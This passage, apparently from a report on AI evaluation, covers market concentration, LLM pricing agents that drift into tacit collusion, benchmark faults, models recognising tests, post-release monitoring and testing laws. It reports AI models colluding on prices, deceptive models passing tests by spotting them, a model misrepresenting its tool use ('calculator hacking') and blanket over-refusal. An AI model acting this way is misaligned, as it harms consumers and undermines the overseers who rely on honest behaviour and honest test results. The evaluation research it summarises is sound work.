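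These are countries' shares, which matter to a government that fears losing access, but they don't show how strongly companies compete. The same national share could mean a near-monopoly or several strong competitors. Economists often measure concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. American merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If one American company owned the whole 75%, it would add 75², or 5,625, to the index. If four companies shared it equally, they would together add 4 × 18.75², or about 1,406.

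The index also depends on where the evaluator draws the boundaries of the market. If a hospital can choose among ten chatbots but all ten run on the same two companies' servers and the same maker's chips, those suppliers may still be able to raise costs for everyone. Evaluators therefore need to measure the markets for chips, cloud services and models separately, and record which companies own shares in each other or have exclusive contracts.

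High market concentration does not by itself show harm. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, so competition among model developers currently seems strong. But prices might have fallen even faster with more competitors, and developers may be selling at a loss to win customers. The profit margin on each sale is a more direct measure of market power. If a chip costs £6,000 to make and sells for £30,000, the margin is (30,000 − 6,000) / 30,000, or 80%. Part of that margin pays for past research, though, so a high margin is a reason to investigate but does not prove abuse.

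Evaluators can also test for market power by measuring switching costs. They can move a real task, such as a council's benefits chatbot, to a competitor's model and record the time, money and accuracy lost. If the move would cost £200,000, the supplier could raise its annual price by a large part of that before the council left. Concentration may also affect pay where a few employers dominate, but measuring that requires the labour data covered in the previous section.

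### An experiment with pricing agents

AI could also raise prices in markets with several sellers, if the sellers' pricing agents learn not to compete. For *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer placed agents based on GPT-4 in a simulated market. The main experiment went like this:

1. Two agents each set the price of a competing product. Their instructions told them to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion.
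2. In each round, an agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes that it had written to itself. The agents couldn't send each other messages.
3. Each agent updated its notes and chose a price.
4. A formula worked out the sales. The cheaper product attracted more customers, and some customers bought nothing if both prices were high.
5. The agents repeated this for 300 rounds.
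6. The researchers compared the final prices with two benchmarks: the price that competing sellers would charge, and the price that a single owner of both products would charge.

The agents settled on prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected these prices, which were higher when the instructions stressed protecting profits than when they pointed out that a lower price sells more units. The agents' notes often expressed concern about starting a price war, and further analysis suggested that this concern helped keep prices high.

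The researchers had also tested the model as the only seller in a market. It found a price close to the most profitable one, as an honest seller would want pricing software to do. The harm appeared only when a second agent joined the market, so a developer who tested the model alone would have missed it.

A useful score for such experiments comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which used simpler programs that learn by trial and error:

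collusion score = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If a seller would earn £100 under competition and £150 under monopoly, and the agents earn £140 each, the score is 80%. Calvano and colleagues found scores of roughly 70% to 90% with two sellers. When they forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high level. Punishing a price cut in this way is typical of a cartel, whereas high prices alone could also mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete.

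### Do real markets behave the same way?

Real markets differ from these simulations in ways that mostly make collusion harder. Costs change, new sellers arrive, managers override the software, and customers look elsewhere. Adding sellers also lowered the score in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, to 64% with three and 56% with four. The programs in that experiment needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, too many for any real shop. Language models remove that last obstacle, because they start with a general understanding of business and reached high prices within a few hundred rounds.

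The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied local markets after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In markets with two stations, profit margins rose only when both adopted the software. Margins didn't rise at stations with no local competitor, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just helping stations set better prices.

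The researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station changed its prices. Some stations may therefore be in the wrong group. The software also predates agents based on language models. Even so, the finding suggests that the simulations are relevant to real markets, though we can't use it to estimate how much an AI agent would add to the price of a hotel room or a sofa.

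An agent's notes can contain remarks about avoiding a price war, which may help regulators investigate. But a company could stop its agents from keeping notes, and what a model writes isn't always a true account of why it chose a price. Competition law mainly forbids agreements between companies, and two agents that separately learn to keep prices high may not have made one, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

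### Testing many systems together

Evaluators can adapt the same design to agents that trade shares, bid for advertising or negotiate contracts. They put the agents in a simulated market and compare the results with what they calculate would happen under normal competition. Then they change one feature at a time, such as the number of agents, the instructions or the mix of developers, and add a sudden shock. A group containing only copies of one model is a good place to start, because copies of a popular product will often interact with each other.

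Evaluators cannot test every combination of models. With 20 models, there are 190 possible pairs and 15,504 possible groups of five, before counting different instructions. Evaluators have to choose the groups most likely to interact in practice, which requires data on which firms use which models. They also have to make assumptions about how the simulated market works. If the simulated customers never shop around, for example, the agents can keep prices high more easily than they could in a real market.

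A developer can test copies of its own model against each other, but it usually can't include its competitors' agents or its customers' private instructions. A competition authority or central bank could run a shared test market where companies connect their agents without handing over the models. It could then check the results against real prices, as the petrol study did, by comparing places where one seller has adopted an agent with places where all sellers have.

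## Checking whether test results hold in real use

A simulated market is useful only if real sellers behave like the simulated ones. Every safety evaluation depends on a similar assumption, which readers can often check from the published report. The table lists five common faults.

| Fault | What to look for in the report | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The test measures something else | The exact task and scoring rule | A useless system could score well, or the score changes when only the answer format does |
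| The answers were in the training data | Results on new, unpublished questions | The model does much worse on new questions of the same difficulty |
| The sample is too small | The number of cases and the margin of error | The margin is missing, or is larger than the difference in the headline |
| The tested version differs from the released one | Dates, settings, instructions, tools and filters | The report gives only a product name |
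| The model recognised the test | A comparison with real conversations | The model behaves differently when testers make the test more realistic |

### Does the test measure the right thing?

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. A test that only counts refusals falls short of this, because it rewards blanket refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, therefore also reports a statistic called Youden's J. In this setting it amounts to:

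J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A perfect model has a J of 1, and a model that refuses dangerous and ordinary requests equally often has a J of 0. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the comparison, but its J was close to 0, so a laboratory that chose the model with the most refusals would get one that refused dangerous and ordinary requests at nearly the same rate. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7, although it refused only about half as often.

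Some faults don't show up in benchmark scores. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm. These models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors that included unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their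 chance-corrected agreement was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences.

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as loneliness. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that AI evaluators should borrow their methods, and separate four levels of measurement. For dependence on an AI companion, these might be:

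1. Background concept: the everyday idea that someone can rely on a chatbot too much.
2. Systematised concept: a precise definition, such as giving up time with other people for the app and failing to cut down.
3. Measurement instrument: a questionnaire about these two things.
4. Individual measurements: the answers one user gives in March.

AI researchers often write a questionnaire about an everyday idea, such as dependence, without first defining it. If two studies then disagree about whether AI companions cause dependence, readers can't tell whether the results conflict or the researchers meant different things by the word. Users and their families can also object to a written definition, even if they know no statistics.

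A good definition can still lead to a bad questionnaire, so evaluators have to check the answers against other evidence. People with high dependence scores should also record fewer visits in their diaries. If the scores rise mainly with enthusiasm for technology, the questionnaire is probably measuring that enthusiasm rather than dependence.

### Contamination, small samples and changed versions

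*Contamination* means that a model's training data included the test questions or very similar ones. Bean, Kearns and colleagues point out that this is likely even when developers act in good faith. Developers also keep the training methods that do well on a popular benchmark, which can inflate scores in a similar way. Models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of school mathematics, than on the originals.

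Suppose a model gets 90% of 500 published questions right, but only 78% of 500 new ones written to the same standard. The 78% is the better guide to how it will handle questions from real users. Evaluators can prevent much of this gap by keeping some questions private and replacing them regularly, but outsiders then can't check whether those questions are any good.

Small samples are easier to spot. If one model gives acceptable answers to 92% of 200 prompts and another to 89% of a different 200, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3 to +9 points, so the second model could well be better. Each model would need to answer about 730 prompts before the interval around a 3-point gap excluded zero.

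Test results may not hold in real use even when the version names match. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI had changed the system's instructions in the meantime, which may explain part of the variation. Buyers can protect themselves by rerunning a sample of the published test on the product they are offered.

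### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 81% test only for predefined risks, typically with a fixed list of prompts. A list of prompts about racial stereotypes, for example, won't reveal that a chatbot encourages delusions. Only two of the 210 benchmarks looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

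About 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, which can count an insult and a lethal drug dose as equal failures. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. In 68% of the benchmarks, the model answers only one message, so they can't detect harms that develop over a long conversation, such as romance scams. About a third of the benchmarks state which risks they don't cover.

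Yu and colleagues found the benchmarks by keyword search and stopped adding more when they saw no new patterns, so the percentages may not hold for all benchmarks. But a buyer can easily check a particular benchmark for the same weaknesses.

Their advice comes largely from safety engineering. They recommend that designers list the blind spots of each benchmark, search for new kinds of failure, and base severity levels on an established scale, as trauma doctors do with injuries. They also recommend combining failure rates with data on how often people make each kind of request.

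One of their examples shows how much this can matter. Llama 3 Instruct 8B refused 80.2% of a benchmark's prompts about sexual content and 79.3% of those about violence and extremism, so the two risks look equal. But in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content had a prevalence of 5.93%, compared with 0.79% for violence and extremism. Multiplying each by the share of prompts the model didn't refuse gives:

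- Sexual content: 0.198 × 5.93% = 1.17%
- Violence and extremism: 0.207 × 0.79% = 0.16%

By this estimate, users would encounter the first about seven times as often. The first doesn't necessarily do more harm, since one answer that helps an extremist could do more damage than thousands of explicit stories. WildChat's users may also differ from other people, and they don't word their requests the way benchmark designers do.

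Yu and colleagues also suggest adding a safety margin. For example, an evaluator who finds one failure in 10,000 conversations might plan for one in 1,000. The margin makes sense if the test resembles ordinary use, but if the testers chose prompts likely to make the model fail, the real failure rate may already be far below the measured one.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model in the study was also its best at this.

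The gap was even wider in Williams and colleagues' study. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of records from each type of conventional test as tests, but it classified only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations that way. It often relied on simple clues, such as exam-style questions.

These studies asked the models directly, so they don't show how often a model suspects a test without being prompted. Some models mention such suspicions in their written reasoning, but others may not. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the translations showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time, though Claude never mentioned any. The rate was 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% in real use. The translations sometimes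 invent details, so these figures are approximate.

It is less clear how much this awareness changes behaviour. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, models that detect a test may try harder to pass it, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because nobody seems to be at risk. Test results can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it would be in real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, but examined the change in behaviour closely in just one open model.

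*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

A simple calculation shows what this does to a good result. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would deceive its users. The test catches 90% of deceptive models, and honest models always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to:

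(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = about 2%

Now suppose that deceptive models often recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 30% of them. After a pass, the chance is:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = about 15%

If a model recognises that it is being tested, a pass is only weak evidence of honesty. Test awareness matters most for behaviour that the model is able to change, and much less for mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge. For example, a model that can't translate "antibiotics" into Tigrinya will fail whether or not it recognises the test.

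Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from such access, but its account of the problem is consistent with the other evidence. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also recommends better access for outsiders and stronger safeguards after release.

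### Testing a new model on old conversations

Another remedy is to make the test out of real use. Williams and colleagues did this for several versions of ChatGPT:

1. They took a random sample of conversations with the current model and removed identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model wrote the next reply.
4. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gave a forecast for each.
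5. After the release, they measured the same things in real conversations and compared the results with the forecasts.

GPT-5.2 classified these simulated conversations as real use about as often as it did real conversations. The researchers also compared the method with an older one, which reused prompts that had caused problems before. In the categories where they could compare the two, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold after release, the new method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time and the older method 54% of the time.

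However, only 11 of the 20 category forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attributed the error mainly to differences between the test set-up and the real product.

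Like other capability tests, the method can miss rare failures and doesn't measure what happens to the person who reads the answer.

Only a developer has recent private conversations, but outsiders can use public ones. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with the public WildChat dataset, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, at least for ordinary chat.

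### Monitoring after release

Tracking a system in use, or *post-release monitoring*, can correct a misleading test result, but each source of evidence has its own gaps.

Developers can analyse usage without staff reading people's conversations. Software removes names and account details, a model sorts the conversations into categories, and the company publishes only totals. Removing names isn't always enough, since a question about a rare disease in a small village may identify the person who asked it. The data can also be unrepresentative. OpenAI's study left out business customers, temporary chats and users who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models, and the excluded conversations may be the most sensitive ones. Usage data also don't show what users do after a conversation, so a developer that wants to know whether a user went to hospital has to ask them.

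Incident databases collect reports of harm, mostly from the news. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from the AIAAIC Repository and 7,027 from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The three define incidents differently and may list the same event, so adding up their entries would not give the number of incidents. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that classifies the AI Incident Database's entries by risk and severity, which makes them easier to search but does not provide an independent count.

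*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains why so many harms never reach a database. Someone has to recognise that AI was at fault, someone has to report it, and the database has to pick up the report. If each step happened 20% of the time, the database would contain only 8 of every 1,000 incidents. It is likely to include a shocking answer from an American chatbot, but probably not a credit-scoring model that penalises certain neighbourhoods in a country where few people speak English.

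Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that some reports take months to appear. Incident databases can therefore help identify what kinds of harm occur, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common those harms are.

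Complaints can reveal harms too small for newspapers to cover, but only if the victims know that something went wrong. The cleaner whom the council's chatbot wrongly turned away from housing benefit has no reason to complain if she believes the answer. To find people like her, the council could have caseworkers recheck a random sample of the live system's answers. An auditor could also send it invented cases. Both methods test the version people use, with its real instructions and filters.

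Official statistics on jobs, hospital admissions or fraud include people who never knew that AI was involved, but they rarely record AI's role and are often published months after the event.

### Who can see what

| Evidence | Who can see it | What it mainly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data | The developer, and businesses that run the system | What happens after the conversation |
| Incident databases | Anyone | Harms that nobody reports |
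| Complaints | The company or public body that receives them | Victims who don't know or don't complain |
| Audits of live systems | The auditor and the client | Problems outside the sample |
| Official statistics | Statistical offices, while the public sees totals | Whether AI caused the loss |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly contain brief descriptions of incidents, while developers can keep detailed records of what their systems did. A journalist may learn that an agent deleted a firm's files, but only the developer or the firm may be able to find out why. If they don't share their records, other companies can't learn from the mistake. Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents.

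Downloadable, or *open-weight*, models are harder to track because people can run them on their own computers, change them and pass them on under another name. A scam message that a victim forwards to the police usually carries no sign of which model wrote it. Download counts are a poor measure of use because one downloaded copy may serve a million customers while another may never be run.

Researchers can learn something about how people use open-weight models by surveying users and asking the companies that host the models for usage totals. They can also download a model and examine its internal activity without the developer's permission. The downloaded copy doesn't change unless someone changes it, so researchers can repeat a test on the same model years later.

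### When incidents rise and the rate falls

We can tell little about a system's safety from its number of incidents unless we also know how much people use it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample except Alphabet. Both companies have huge numbers of users and attract heavy press coverage, so their higher incident counts don't show that their products are more dangerous than a small competitor's.

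As in the earlier medical example, the total can rise while the rate falls. Here are invented figures for one chatbot:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 200 | 300 |
| Conversations | 2 billion | 6 billion |
| Reported incidents per billion conversations | 100 | 50 |

A newspaper could report that incidents rose by 50% and the developer could reply that the rate had halved, and both could be correct. The rate is more useful to someone deciding whether to use the chatbot, but a health service that has to treat the victims needs to plan for the total number of incidents.

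Both figures could still mislead if the share of incidents that people report has changed. Suppose people reported 10% of incidents in the first year but only 5% in the second, because chatbot failures were no longer news. The true number would have risen from 2,000 to 6,000 while the rate stayed at one per million conversations, so the apparent improvement would come entirely from the drop in reporting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares incidents with usage for insurers, suggests that growing under-reporting outweighs the extra reports that come with public attention. Developers' figures can instead make abuse appear to rise, because a company that invests in detecting it will find more.

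The measured rate of harm also depends on the unit of use. If longer conversations replace short ones, the rate per conversation may rise while the rate per message stays the same. For a specific harm, the evaluator should count only the relevant uses, for example by dividing mental health incidents by the number of conversations about mental health rather than by the number of all conversations.

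*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes methods like those epidemiologists use for disease. It combines incident reports with estimates of use, corrects for delays in reporting, and uses Google search trends to help separate a real increase in incidents from a burst of attention. These corrections are worth making, but search trends can't reveal harms that nobody has noticed.

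### Are poor tests worse than none?

Yu and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results can create a "false sense of security". Some critics go further and say a poor test is worse than no test. Whether they are right depends on what people would have done without the test.

Suppose a hospital's chatbot would produce 100 dangerous answers a year. If a nurse reads every answer first and catches 90 of them, 10 reach patients. If the chatbot then passes a weak test and the hospital stops using the nurse as a result, all 100 reach patients, so the test has made things much worse. But if the hospital had planned to launch the chatbot without a nurse anyway, a weak test that led the developer to fix even 20 of the errors would have reduced the number from 100 to 80.

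Many consumer products need no approval before release, so even weak tests of them are probably better than nothing. The critics' case is stronger for certificates and official approvals, where a pass can lead people to drop other precautions. Poor tests can also discourage better ones, because a company that can advertise a high refusal rate has less reason to pay for a six-month study of its users.

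As with tests for bias, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. The hospital could therefore have its nurse keep checking answers after the chatbot passes, and reduce the checks only once her records show that dangerous answers are rare.

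## What laws and public bodies require to be tested

A hospital can decide whether a nurse checks its chatbot's answers, but the hospital's location determines whether anyone had to test the chatbot beforehand. An *evaluation regime* is the set of laws, public programmes and company rules that determine what is tested, by whom and with what consequence. In most regimes, the laws and public programmes focus on the most powerful models and on catastrophes. Requirements to test for discrimination or bad advice are mainly found in China's rules and in a part of European Union law that won't apply until December 2027.

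### The European Union's rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Of these providers, only those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them for safety. In the Act, this term means large-scale harm specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

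*Article 55* of the AI Act (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website) requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The explanatory *Recital 114* (on the European Commission's site) calls for evaluation before a model's first release and allows either the provider or an outsider to do it.

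A voluntary Code of Practice spells out how to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed it. A company that doesn't sign still has to show that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every signatory must assess:

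- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of human control over a model.
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

When signatories to the Code look for other systemic risks, they must also consider a longer list that includes discrimination, privacy, public mental health, economic security, concentration of power and sexual images of children or of adults who haven't consented. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. A developer could argue that discrimination doesn't meet this condition, because GPT-3.5 favoured white applicants in 2023 while several later models showed no clear gap. It might then leave discrimination out of its full assessment and still comply with the Code.

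The experts who led the drafting of the chapter favour a narrow reading. They asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier, and expected the duties to cover only 5 to 15 companies. The Commission's own description, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), is a little wider and lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four named risks. Whether developers have to test their largest models for bias may depend on which reading the regulator adopts.

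The developer does most of the testing. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether the result is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed or a proper search finds nobody suitable. Under the safety chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That is four weeks, as long as participants spent using ChatGPT in the trial on loneliness. A developer that allowed only the minimum could do plenty of red teaming, but wouldn't have time to recruit people for such a trial, run it and analyse the results.

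The European Commission's AI Office receives the developer's full report on the model, normally by the day of release. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers can remove commercially sensitive details.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, and order the provider to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare adds that the office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. The office could therefore check a developer's results itself if it has enough skilled staff. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting urged the Commission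 to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

### Hiring, credit and other high-risk uses

The Act's rules for high-risk systems address everyday harms more directly. According to the National Law Review, they cover AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, will have to test it against measures chosen in advance, examine its data for bias and monitor it after sale. Public bodies, and banks that use AI to score borrowers, will have to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. In most of these areas, providers check their own compliance.

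These rules were due to apply in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The regulation's preamble explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This concern is reasonable because companies required to test without an agreed method may produce results that nobody can compare, as happened with New York City's bias audits.

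The delay will still have effects after 2027. The amending articles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempt systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 may therefore never have to test it under these rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

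The same regulation makes bias testing easier. Many of New York City's audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and European companies often hesitate to process such data because privacy law gives some of it, including race, extra protection. Providers and users of AI systems may now process this specially protected data when it is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Most of them are not required to do so, so an employer can still choose not to check whether its tool discriminates.

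National equality bodies can also obtain documents about an AI system from the authority that supervises it. If an equality body takes up a rejected applicant's case, the applicant might then benefit from a test that the provider never published.

### The ban on "nudification" systems

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make such material, or if the provider lacks adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without major technical changes. Users break the law only if they deliberately make the material.

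Providers will find it hard to comply with the ban without testing, although it doesn't prescribe a test. The preamble to the European Union's law says adequate safeguards must "demonstrably" prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, including when users try to get round them. A provider can show this only by trying the kinds of requests an abuser would make. The law sets no maximum failure rate, so a company whose filter stops 999 of 1,000 attempts can't tell from the text whether that is good enough. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

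Testing whether a system can produce child abuse images can expose the tester to prosecution. The preamble also says that the ban should not prevent red teaming to check compliance, where national law provides a defence for such work. An evaluator who is protected in one member state could still commit a crime in another. In November 2025, the British government announced similar plans to let authorised testers check whether models can produce these images.

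### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk". Before they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, including any they haven't released.

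The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- Give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
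- Evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes nearly every social and economic harm. The AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled less than $1 billion and came from thousands of separate complaints rather than one incident, so they would not qualify even if a single model had caused them all. A criminal who directs a chatbot to write romantic messages is also overseeing it, so losses from such a scam might not count, whatever their size. Suicides linked to a chatbot would also be separate incidents, however many there were.

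A bad test result doesn't automatically stop a release in California. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish required information, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or doesn't follow its own framework. A developer can therefore comply by setting itself a lenient standard, meeting it and publishing the result.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends this approach. Companies know most about their models, so the state trusts them to design the tests and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The law is meant to ease the evidence dilemma by giving lawmakers more evidence. This is a sensible start, but the evidence will concern weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, so Californian lawmakers won't learn from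 it whether AI has made it harder for graduates to find work.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

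California has repeatedly debated whether to require outside audits. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required them every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An early version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before passing the law. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. Mandatory audits would make it harder for a company to exaggerate its safety work. But if California kept its present definition of catastrophic risk, the auditors would have no reason to look at discrimination, bad advice or dependence.

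### Federal tests of hacking ability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, led to a framework for testing whether AI models can carry out cyber attacks. The order doesn't require developers to take part. The government aims to test each model before it becomes widely available. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework by its August deadline and began talks about the next steps.

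The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. National security agencies build a classified benchmark. If a model scores above a classified threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't publicly define. The government then asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners" receive it. These partners include companies that run critical infrastructure, which can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses. A high score therefore leads mainly to early access for the government and doesn't prevent the model's release.

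Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders can't check whether it measures real hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, check the assessments. It also wants the government to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since none exist.

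### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before and after release, with the developers' agreement. It has no law to enforce and can't stop a release. The experts who drafted the EU's safety chapter cite it as an example of good recruitment, because it pays well by government standards and has hired leading researchers from AI companies.

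When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the institute does study risks other than weapons and hacking, including criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Some of its researchers ran the large experiments on political persuasion, and it has surveyed people in the UK about using AI for emotional support. The separate AI Economics Institute covers effects on work.

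China requires much more testing of ordinary chatbots. Companies must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before launching a generative AI service that is offered to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion. A national standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The risks include discrimination, privacy violations, damage to someone's reputation, and unreliable answers from services in sensitive fields such as medicine.

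The company may test the service itself or hire someone else to do it. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The company must also show that the service refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a service can't pass by refusing everything. A service that just met both limits would have a Youden's J (the first refusal rate minus the second) of 0.9.

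A service that doesn't meet these requirements can't lawfully launch. But a service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and a sample of this size would usually miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", so the test partly measures how well a chatbot censors political speech. The authorities publish lists of registered services but not their detailed results, so it is hard for outsiders to distinguish how well a chatbot censors political speech from how well it handles the other risks.

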